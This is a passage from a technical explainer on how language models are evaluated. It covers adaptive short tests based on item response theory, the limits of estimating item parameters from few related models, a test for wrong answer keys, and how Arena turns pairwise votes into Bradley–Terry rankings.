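| Fixed subset of highly discriminating items | 0.71 | 0.63 |
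| Random items | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With about 2% of the items, the adaptive method put roughly one in eight pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with one in five for random items. The fixed subset did almost as well as the adaptive method, and each did best on four of the nine combinations.

The last column comes from a separate trial with three models from families the researchers had left out when estimating the difficulties. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five combinations but mostly in reverse on the two that used TruthfulQA. Three models make only three pairs, so these averages are rough, but they show that a fixed subset can fail without warning.

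When the adaptive method ranked one model above another, the order was right 99% of the time. This was partly because it left 51% of pairs tied, whereas the full benchmarks left only 26% unresolved. A short test can therefore give a reliable partial ranking, but it can't order models that are nearly equal.

The 2% figure excludes the runs needed to estimate the item difficulties. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four settings each on every item, which is 68 full runs. The method therefore reduces total computation only after about 70 evaluations. A laboratory testing hundreds of versions of a model would easily reach that number, but someone comparing five models would not.

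### Predicting the full score

Chosen items can quickly lose their advantage over random ones when the goal is to predict a score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive and random items on their eight safety benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted 2PL to three-quarters of the models and predicted the full scores of the rest. They used the same regression for adaptive and random subsets, so any difference came from the choice of items.

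About ten adaptively chosen items were enough for good predictions on three benchmarks: HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. The prediction errors were 18–34% lower than with ten random items, and the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the rankings from the full benchmarks. With 25 items, the advantage in prediction error shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A likely reason is that the most informative items run out, while a random sample becomes more representative of the benchmark as it grows.

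No single short test could replace all eight benchmarks. Models with high abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have low abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, since a model that refuses more often does better on the first two and worse on the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three separate traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and built a fixed 25-item test for each. The refusal strictness test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. Choosing the items hardly helped for contextual harm, where the error was 0.065 compared with 0.067.

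Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt questioned whether choosing items is worthwhile. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesAME* that it is. Their method assumes that a new model will probably have similar results on two items if earlier models did. It picks the item whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the full score, and stops when the estimate is stable and its 95% interval is narrow enough.

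Most of the improvement they found came from using earlier models' results, not from choosing the questions. They compared methods on six benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, across all subset sizes, for new models both within and above the range of the earlier ones. Using earlier models' results to interpret a random sample reduced the error by 10–35% compared with the sample's plain average. Choosing the questions reduced it by a further 5–13%, but only in five of the twelve comparisons. In the other seven, too many questions had identical results among the earlier models, so the method fell back on random selection.

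Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried two more elaborate versions, one better suited to right-or-wrong scores and another that used the text of the prompts, but neither improved the predictions. The 2PL method did worse than the plain average of a random sample on five of the six benchmarks, even for new models within the range of the earlier ones. The researchers note that item response models need results from hundreds of models or more, which may partly explain the 2PL result.

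Bowyer and colleagues drop the ability estimate altogether. They choose items whose results are closely related to the full score but overlap little with each other. A regression then predicts the full score from individual answers and pairs of answers. The table shows results with 10% of the items and 30 earlier models, averaged over seven benchmarks. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Kendall's τ, similar models | Kendall's τ, stronger models |
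|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen items with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Average of random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Corrected average of random items | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For models similar to the earlier ones, regression predicted scores and rankings most accurately. Regression on the items that tinyBenchmarks selects also improved that method's predictions. This is good evidence that predicting a benchmark score doesn't require an item response model. It is weaker evidence against adaptive testing, because Bowyer and colleagues compared only fixed subsets. Thirty models are also few for fitting item parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that metabench needs more. But with even fewer earlier models, tinyBenchmarks had the lower errors.

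### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

The methods rank in the opposite order in the columns for stronger models. For these tests, Bowyer and colleagues took the earlier models from the bottom half of each benchmark's ranking and the new ones from the top 30%. The regression's error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points, and it put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Its training data, all from weak models, had no examples of high scores, and a strong model may solve nearly every item in the subset. The plain average of a random sample was barely affected because it doesn't use earlier models.

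The corrected average in the last row uses earlier models more cautiously. It takes the new model's average on a random sample and adjusts it if earlier models' results suggest the sample was easier or harder than the remaining items. If the sample was easier, the estimate comes down. This method had the lowest error for stronger models, but its lead over the plain average was within the margin of uncertainty.

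Adaptive tests have a related problem. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the items no earlier model solved all get about the same maximum difficulty, because the data don't separate them. A much stronger model soon reaches these items, which the test can't rank by difficulty. If the model solves most of them, each answer also provides little information. With a discrimination of 1.5, an item provides 0.56 units of information about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, but only 0.024 about a model three units above it. The test would then need about 23 times as many items for the same precision.

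Cordero Encinar and colleagues had better results when they treated the ten best models on each benchmark as new and left out the next 20%. Their method's error was still 10–31% lower than the plain average's on the six benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. The 2PL method did worse than the plain average on all six, and its error was at least three times as high on three of them. So past results can still help with a stronger model, if the method relies more on the new model's own answers as they come in.

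Short tests are therefore safest for frequent checks on models similar to those used to calibrate the tests, such as successive versions of one model during training. For a new model that may be the strongest yet, a random sample or the full benchmark is a better choice. The new model's answers can help re-estimate the item parameters, which Hofmann and colleagues recommend doing regularly. But if the model solves almost everything, re-estimation won't be enough, and the benchmark will need harder items.

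## When can item response estimates be trusted?

Item response software estimates an ability for every model and parameters for every item even when there is too little data to support the estimates. Exam boards usually have far more test-takers than items. The Chilean mathematics exam, for example, had over 800 students for every item. Benchmarks tend to have thousands of items and perhaps a hundred models. Many of those models are also versions of a few originals, so their abilities may form clusters instead of the bell curve that standard methods assume.

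### Many items, few models

A model's ability estimate comes from its row of the response matrix, so adding items makes it more precise. Estimating an item's parameters more precisely takes more models, because those estimates come from the item's column. The table shows roughly the best precision possible for a 2PL item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. It assumes that the models' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that we know them exactly.

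| Number of models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination | 95% interval for discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

With 12 models, we can't tell whether the item should get double weight or none. Models' abilities are much easier to estimate. If a benchmark had 5,000 items with this discrimination and a similar spread of difficulties, an average model's ability would have a standard error of about 0.03, provided the item parameters were right.

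Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With 1,000 models, raising the number of items from 200 to 5,000 made the ability estimates more accurate but hardly improved the item parameter estimates. Adding models while keeping the items fixed improved the item parameter estimates, and the ability estimates stayed about as accurate as before. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that the error in item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. They also note that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of models.

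Real data with few models show a similar contrast. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats 17 models as test-takers whose task is to mark students' answers. On one dataset, ability estimates from two halves of the answers had an agreement of 0.999, while difficulty estimates from two halves of the models had an agreement of 0.896. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used item response models to measure how similar a benchmark's items are. With only 18 models, results from different groups of models had correlations ranging from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another.

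Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and generated response matrices with three item response formulas. They then tried to recover the original values by marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale better could produce unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or abilities did not follow a bell curve. Researchers with a large benchmark may therefore have to use the methods that most need a large and varied set of models. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking the sample size and running diagnostics before relying on the estimates.

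Two other studies reported problems with particular programs. Qu and colleagues found in simulations that a popular variational inference program was much less accurate than the alternatives, although they mostly used its default settings. They attribute the EM program's failures to items with nearly constant results or nearly the same results as another item. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, stopped using variational inference for 2PL and 3PL because the prior influenced the estimates far more than the data did.

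### Why related models count for less

A hundred models can contain much less information than a hundred strangers. Suppose they come from ten families of ten, and the results of two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.5 on an item, even after allowing for ability. For estimating how hard the item is, the number of independent models is in effect

100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The standard error of the difficulty rises from 0.22 to about 0.52, but software that assumes independence would still report 0.22. Removing near-copies, as Land and Bikel did, helps only partly. They accept that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

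A model's family can also affect its ranking. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. For high school government and politics, they plotted each model's ability against the average probability it gave to the right option. The points formed several curved bands, and one that stood out consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models with the same average could therefore have different abilities depending on their family. The bands almost merged when the researchers weighted each question in the average by its discrimination. As they explain, this follows from the equation for ability, so it isn't evidence that the families have become comparable.

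The models in the study also determine which items look useful. In the same data, the average discrimination was 12 times as high for government and politics as for high school mathematics. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 mathematics items. Most of the mathematics items were far too hard for the average model in the study. They might separate stronger models well, and the politics items might be too easy to be useful for those models.

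### When one ability is not enough

Under 1PL and 2PL, a model with a higher ability has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relax this assumption by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map. The log-odds of a right answer become

θ − b − (distance between the model and the item),

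so a model does better than its ability suggests on items close to it. They fitted the map to 1,348 models and the 5,761 items of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

Items on the map often lay close together because they had the same correct answer, such as "Yes". Three models' results on Web of Lies, a logic task, show how this can happen:

| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Accuracy |
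|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 91.6% |

The data record only whether each answer was right, but the first two rows are what we would expect from one model that always answers "Yes" and another that always answers "No". A single ability score can't represent this difference.

Luo and colleagues then added a term for each model's tendency to do better on items with a particular answer. They focus on a version of Phi-3-mini, which solved 3,253 items, and a version of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 3,239. The totals differ by only 14, but 2,158 items were solved by only one of the two models. Removing the estimated effect of these tendencies from the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

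These are chosen examples. The median model moved 61 places, or about 5% of the list, and only 22 when the researchers let the answer effect differ from task to task. It is also unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on the option letters with one based on the text of the options. Adjusting the letter-based ranking for letter preferences lowered its correlation with the text-based one from 0.98 to 0.88. The adjustment may remove some real skill along with the bias, because items that share a correct answer can have other things in common.

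*Zipbench* (2026) provides more favourable evidence for a single ability. On each of four benchmarks, 20 models' success rates fell along broadly the same ordering of items from easy to hard, and stronger models' rates fell at harder items. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement also concludes that 1PL and 2PL fit benchmark data well. This evidence is compatible with Luo and colleagues' findings. *Zipbench* plots success rates over groups of neighbouring items, so two models that solve different items of similar difficulty would look the same. A single ability can therefore describe the broad difference between weak and strong models but miss most of the difference between two models with similar scores.

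The modest improvement in prediction supports this reading. In a sample of 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid some answers and predicted them from each model's record on questions with the same task and correct answer. Adding the map consistently reduced the prediction error (log loss), by 6%. The problem is worse when a test mixes separate traits, like the three that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in safety benchmarks.

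### Do item parameters survive translation?

If difficulty and discrimination are properties of an item, they should stay about the same when someone translates it. Dhar and colleagues checked this with about 100 language models with under 20 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and a broad knowledge test in seven (Global MMLU). They fitted the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models separately in each language.

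Difficulty estimates carried over between languages better than estimates of the guessing floor or discrimination. Under 3PL, the average correlation between two languages' difficulty rankings was 0.47 on the mathematics problems and 0.51 on the knowledge test. The correlation was about 0.35 on both for the guessing floor, and only about 0.10 for discrimination. Noise from having few models probably explains part of the low figure for discrimination, but it can't explain all of it, because estimates from two halves of the models agreed strongly within a language.

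In the same study, some individual items became harder or easier than the language as a whole would suggest. Compared with English, this happened to 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the knowledge items on average. Among those items, the shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. Such shifts were most common in Swahili and Telugu. An ability estimated in Swahili with English item parameters could therefore be badly wrong, even if the translation made the test no harder overall.

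Simpler formulas gave more dependable short tests on one of two benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues picked half the items in one language and used them to rank models in another, leaving some models out of the fitting. On the knowledge test, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 with 1PL, 0.78 with 2PL and 0.73 with 3PL. On the mathematics problems, all three correlations were between 0.95 and 0.96. The short knowledge tests had only about 33 items, so their results are noisy. But choosing items by their average accuracy did as well as 1PL on both benchmarks, which suggests that the extra parameters added more error than information.

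### Finding faulty items

Land and Bikel developed a test for wrong answer keys. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker models do, so if they match it less often, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel applied the test to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including some in which a model has to pick the best of several answers.

They first dropped 1,822 items, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer. They estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 remaining items on which success was at least weakly correlated with success on the rest of the subset. This kept most of the suspicious items from distorting the ability scale. With the abilities fixed, they fitted the 4PL formula to each of the 19,164 items twice. One fit forced the ceiling, d, to be 1, so the curve could only rise or stay flat. The other forced d to be 0, which turns the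 formula into

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))).

The falling curve drops from c to zero as ability rises. The test score is this curve's average log-likelihood per model minus the rising curve's, and the test flags an item when the score is positive.

Suppose half the models have an ability of −1 and match the key 70% of the time, and the other half have an ability of 1 and match it 20% of the time. The falling curve can fit both rates exactly, with an average log-likelihood of −0.556. The rising curve fits best when it is flat at 45%, which gives −0.688. The item's score is the difference, 0.13. With 114 independent models, the answers would be more than three million times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one, though the evidence is weaker if the models are related.

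A free 4PL fit also estimates a ceiling for each item, but most of these estimates are almost exactly 0 or 1, which makes it hard to decide which items to inspect first. The fit can also settle on a poor solution. One mislabelled item had an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, even though a falling curve fitted its answers better.

The test flagged 874 items. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 95% had wrong keys, leaving aside items with no clear best answer. A much simpler method came close: ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%. That is a difference of about seven items in 200, which could easily be luck. Among the top 100 the gap was larger, at 98% against 89%, but it depended on having many models:

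| Number of models | Wrong keys in the top 100, ceiling test | Wrong keys in the top 100, disagreement of the ten best |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, the simple count is just as good. (With seven, it uses all of them.)

All these percentages rely on GPT-5.4's judgement of which keys were wrong. It read other models' arguments for and against each key, and it was also one of the 114 models. Leaving its own answers out of the fit hardly changed the ranking of items, but the main worry remains that strong models may make the same mistakes. If they do, the ceiling test will flag a sound item and GPT-5.4 will wrongly agree that its key is wrong.

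The test for wrong answer keys flagged six of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions written and checked by experts. Land and Bikel treat these as false alarms in which weak models guessed and strong ones agreed on a tempting wrong option. A wrong key could produce the same pattern of answers, so they recommend using the test to choose items for review, not to correct keys automatically. The test also can't examine items that every model answered the same way. In 27 of those, all the generative models disagreed with the key, and the researchers had to inspect them by hand.

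Many of the errors came from rules for building benchmarks. In one example, the supposedly better answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The rate of flagged items was especially high, at 32%, in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a test for models that score other models' answers. Such errors can raise a model's score. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

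*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) audits 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks with PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates 4PL parameters. It concludes that many benchmarks separate the top models poorly, and that a smaller set of items chosen with the method agrees better with human preferences. The first conclusion fits the evidence on saturation, but the detailed item results deserve caution because the study used only 12 models, according to Papernotes' summary. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form just 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern, and the answers provide no basis for giving those items different parameters. Twelve is also a small number of models for comparing how well rankings agree with human preferences. Jiang and colleagues tested neural estimators of this kind and found that scalable methods could fail with small sets of models, among other conditions.

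### Getting more from each model

If new models are hard to find, researchers can get more information from the ones they have. For some models, they can see the probability given to each option on a multiple-choice item. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the same mark to a model that puts 51% on the correct option and one that puts 99% on it. Takayama and Shimizu's method uses the probability itself as the response, so 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right answer and 0.2 of a wrong one. It fits an ordinary 2PL curve and can combine these models with others that have only right-or-wrong marks.

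In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with marks reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models with marks. But adding models with marks to 100 models with probabilities at first made the item parameters less accurate, because the method gives the marks the same weight as the probabilities even though they are noisier. The researchers chose how noisy the simulated probabilities were, so the gain on real benchmarks could be larger or smaller.

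A more serious problem is that probabilities and right-or-wrong marks may not measure the same thing. If a model gives the right option a probability of 60% on every item, its average probability is 60% but its accuracy is 100%. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of data for 22 models, and the marks tended to give higher ability estimates. When they converted the probabilities into marks by taking each model's most probable option, most of the difference in average scores disappeared. A ranking that mixes the two formats could therefore favour models that have only marks.

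The remedy is also hardest to use with the leading models. Many reason at length before answering, so there is no direct probability for the final option, and some developers don't reveal probabilities at all. The remedy is more useful for estimating item parameters from open models. Priors on the item parameters are simpler and work for any model, and they greatly reduced the exaggerated discriminations in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data.

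### What to check in a published ranking

Whether item response estimates can be trusted depends first on the number of models and how many families they come from. With a few dozen models, 1PL difficulties may be usable, but a ranking that depends on separate discriminations for each item is hard to justify. The models should also cover the range of abilities in the ranking. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) picks one model from each interval of an existing ranking and adds a few from the top and bottom. It also reports that its fits passed seven diagnostic checks and compares its results with 2PL and multidimensional versions.

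The next check is whether the formula can predict answers that the researchers hid from it. Land and Bikel hid 10% of the answers and got a log loss of 0.271, compared with 0.339 for a prediction based only on how many models solved each item. A study that ranks models by 2PL or 3PL ability should also show that its formula predicts better than 1PL, since otherwise there is little reason to depart from the accuracy order. Results for separate parts of the benchmark are also useful. Land and Bikel's fit was worst on the parts with the most suspected wrong answer keys.

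A good study also tests the ranking's stability by splitting the items in half, as Li and colleagues did, and by estimating the item parameters again without some of the models, preferably leaving out whole families. The published uncertainty should include errors in the item parameters. Takayama and Shimizu note that their standard errors for the 22 models leave these errors out, which on a long benchmark can make small gaps look much more certain than they are.

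Readers can check an ability ranking by comparing it with plain accuracy and looking at the items behind any large change in rank, but only if the researchers publish the response matrix. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation needs such item-level data for the same reason. With the matrix, anyone can refit the abilities using another formula or another set of models, without paying to run the benchmark again.

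## How do pairwise votes become a ranking?

Many requests to language models, such as writing a poem or planning a trip, have no single right answer. Arena ranks models on such requests by asking the person who wrote the prompt to choose between two answers. Each vote compares only two models, so the site needs a statistical method to combine millions of votes into one score per model.

### From prompt to vote

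Arena's *How It Works* describes the procedure, which the site calls a battle. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors who can't choose can call a tie or say that both answers are bad. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can also keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The average conversation in its data had only 1.3 turns, so most votes judged a single pair of answers.

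Chiang and colleagues give visitors no marking scheme and ask only which answer is better, because they thought it would be hard to get so many different people to mark answers on a consistent scale. A vote therefore doesn't record whether the better answer was any good.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them before learning the models' names. Filters remove conversations in which an answer reveals its source, for example by mentioning GPT or Anthropic. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

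On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so each model had been in about 43,000 comparisons on average. In January 2024, the platform had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Arena first scored models with the Elo system, which chess organisations have used for more than 60 years. Before each game, the system predicts the chance that player A will beat player B from their ratings:

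P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the game, A's rating changes by K(y − P), where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start level, A wins the first ten games and B wins the next ten:

| K | A's lead after ten games | A's lead after twenty games |
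|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 points | −4 points |
| 32 | 221 points | −130 points |

With K = 32, A ends 130 points behind although each player won ten games. If B had won the first ten, A would have ended 130 points ahead. A small K reduces this effect, but then a strong newcomer takes a long time to reach its proper rating.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes. A released language model usually stays the same, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which examined how well Elo suits such fixed competitors, reports that the ratings became stable only after averaging over 100 or more random orders of the same comparisons.

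LMSYS, the research group that then ran the platform, had used the same remedy. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the group shuffled the votes 1,000 times and averaged the results. The scores were stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included the variation from shuffling. In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed, but the intervals improved. The name Elo persisted, and an older LMArena FAQ still described the scores as Elo updates.

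*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two methods are related. After each vote, Elo moves the ratings slightly in the direction that makes that vote more likely. It never returns to earlier votes, so the ratings keep moving. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) also notes that, if true values exist, scores fitted to all the votes converge to them but Elo's running scores don't.

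Fitting all the votes at once works only if each model stays the same, so LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had counted as one model. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that surprised LMSYS. Voters may have preferred the March version, but the mix of voters could also have changed, and the March version had never faced the newest models. LMSYS brought the March version back for another 1,000 votes, and it still did well.

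### Fitting all the votes at once

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a score θ. The log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their scores, so

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B).

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. If we leave ties aside for now, the likelihood of a set of votes is the product of the probabilities of their outcomes:

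L(θ) = Π σ(θ_winner − θ_loser).

The best scores maximize the likelihood L. Once we fix one model's score as the reference point, L has at most one peak, so the starting values and the order of the votes don't affect the answer.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100, but A and C never meet. The odds that A beats B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so θ_A − θ_B = ln 1.5 = 0.405. B's lead over C is the same, so A's lead over C is 0.811. The predicted chance that A beats C is

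σ(0.811) = 69%.

Arena reports scores on a scale that resembles chess ratings. To convert θ to this scale, we multiply it by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and add a constant. A leads B by 0.405 × 173.7, or about 70 points, and leads C by about 141. The constant is arbitrary, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1,500.

With hundreds of models, a computer has to find the scores by repeated adjustment. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge conversations, uses a standard procedure based on strengths γ = e^θ. A's chance of beating B is then γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). In each round, every competitor's new strength is

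(number of wins)/Σ[n/(γ + γ_opponent)],

where n is the number of games against each opponent. In our example, if all the strengths start at 1, A's new strength is 60/(100/2) = 1.2, and B's is 100/(50 + 50) = 1. That puts A 32 points ahead. The lead grows to 50 points after the second round and 60 after the third, and settles at 70.

Logistic regression is another way to get the same scores. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, uses this method. Each vote is a row of data with one column per model. The row has 1 in the column of the model shown first, −1 in the column of the model shown second, and 0 in the rest. Each column's coefficient is that model's score.

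At the peak of the likelihood, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, but the formula may not match the result for every pair. Suppose A and C meet, and A wins 60 of 100 votes against C as well. No set of scores can give A a 60% chance against both B and C while also giving B a 60% chance against C. The best fit puts A 47 points ahead of B and 94 ahead of C. It predicts that A wins 57% of votes against B and 63% against C, for a total of 120 wins, which equals the actual number. Testing is needed to find out whether a single score per model fits real votes well enough.

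Here are some scores from Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, with the share of votes the formula predicts the leader would get against each model. A tie counts as half a vote for each side.

| Model | Arena score | Points behind the leader | Leader's expected vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 20 | 53% |
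| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

Muse Spark 1.2 is in 15th place, yet voters should prefer it to the leader almost half the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, should win more than one vote in five against the leader.

### An opponent in place of an item

The Bradley–Terry formula is the same as the 1PL formula, except that the opponent's score replaces the item's difficulty. Beating a strong opponent is like solving a hard item, and the number of wins corresponds to the number of right answers. If all the models had faced the same opponents equally often, ranking them by score or by wins would give the same order. On Arena they face different opponents, so a model that wins 55% of its votes against strong opponents can rank above one that wins 65% against weak ones.

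A model that has won every vote has no finite best-fitting score, and neither does a model with a perfect test result under 1PL. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* avoids this with a small penalty on extreme scores, which works like a prior. The votes must connect all the models, directly or through other models, just as shared tests must link models that took different benchmarks.

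A Bradley–Terry score is always relative to the other models. If every model improved by the same amount, no score would change. The top score was 1,217 in December 2023 (GPT-4 Turbo) and is 1,527 now, but the 310-point difference measures progress only if both fits used the same zero point. Even then, the scores may not be comparable, because voters now type different prompts and may expect more.

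Prompts have no difficulty parameter in the Bradley–Terry model. If a prompt makes the task harder by the same amount b for both models, the difficulty cancels out:

(θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b) = θ_A − θ_B.

Prompts can still differ in how well they separate two models, much as items differ in discrimination. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only rough estimates, but chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large.

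The gap between two models in the overall ranking therefore depends on which prompts visitors type. Arena deals with this by fitting separate rankings to different kinds of prompt. Its ranking for software and IT prompts used 3,086,586 votes in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon led that ranking by 1 point, compared with 7 points in the overall ranking.

Liu and colleagues add a discrimination parameter for voters. In their version, the chance that voter k prefers A to B is

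σ(a_k(θ_A − θ_B)).

A voter with a large a_k usually agrees with the overall ranking, one with a_k near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative a_k tends to prefer the lower-ranked model. As with 2PL, the unit and direction of the scale are arbitrary, so Liu and colleagues require the a_k values to add up to 1, assuming that most people vote sensibly. In simulations with disruptive voters, the method's scores were 30% as inconsistent as those from ordinary Elo. But the method can't separate careless voters from careful ones with unusual tastes. Giving both less weight makes the ranking more stable but less representative of what people want.

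### What to do with ties

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models were ties. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include a probability for ties, so Arena counted each one as half a win and half a loss.

Other approaches give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, voters call a tie when the difference they perceive between two answers is smaller than a threshold η. The chances of a win and a loss for A are

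σ(θ_A − θ_B − η) and σ(θ_B − θ_A − η),

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to ν√(γ_Aγ_B), while the probabilities of a win for A and a win for B are proportional to γ_A and γ_B. The constant ν sets how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely between models with equal scores.

Suppose A wins 40 votes against B, loses 20 and ties 40:

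| Treatment of ties | A's lead |
|---|---|
| Half a win and half a loss | 70 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 85 points |
| Davidson | 120 points |
| Drop the ties | 120 points |

Every method puts A ahead, but the size of the lead varies a lot. Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls the scores together. Under Davidson's formula, with only two models, the lead depends only on the ratio of wins to losses. So a 70-point gap on one leaderboard may not mean the same as a 70-point gap on another that treats ties differently.

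Ameli and colleagues found that the original Rao–Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Some pairs of language models tied more often than a single tie parameter could explain. Their version gave each language model several tie parameters, which reduced the errors about a hundredfold. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because 20 tie parameters per language model makes 2,580 in total for only 3,455 pairs, but they also report better predictions.

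The ranking changed much less than the fit. Ameli and colleagues compared up to 30 versions and found that the best models' ranks were stable, while weaker models' ranks varied more. How the formula treated ties affected the rankings less than whether it allowed some pairs to be more predictable than others. Counting ties as half-wins therefore seems good enough for a leaderboard whose readers mostly care about the order at the top, but it is a poor choice for predicting how often two models will tie.

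### From scores to intervals and ranks

A hundred votes leave a lot of uncertainty. If A wins 60 of them, the standard error of the log-odds is

1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.204,

or about 35 points on Arena's scale. The 95% interval for A's 70-point lead runs from about 1 point to 140.

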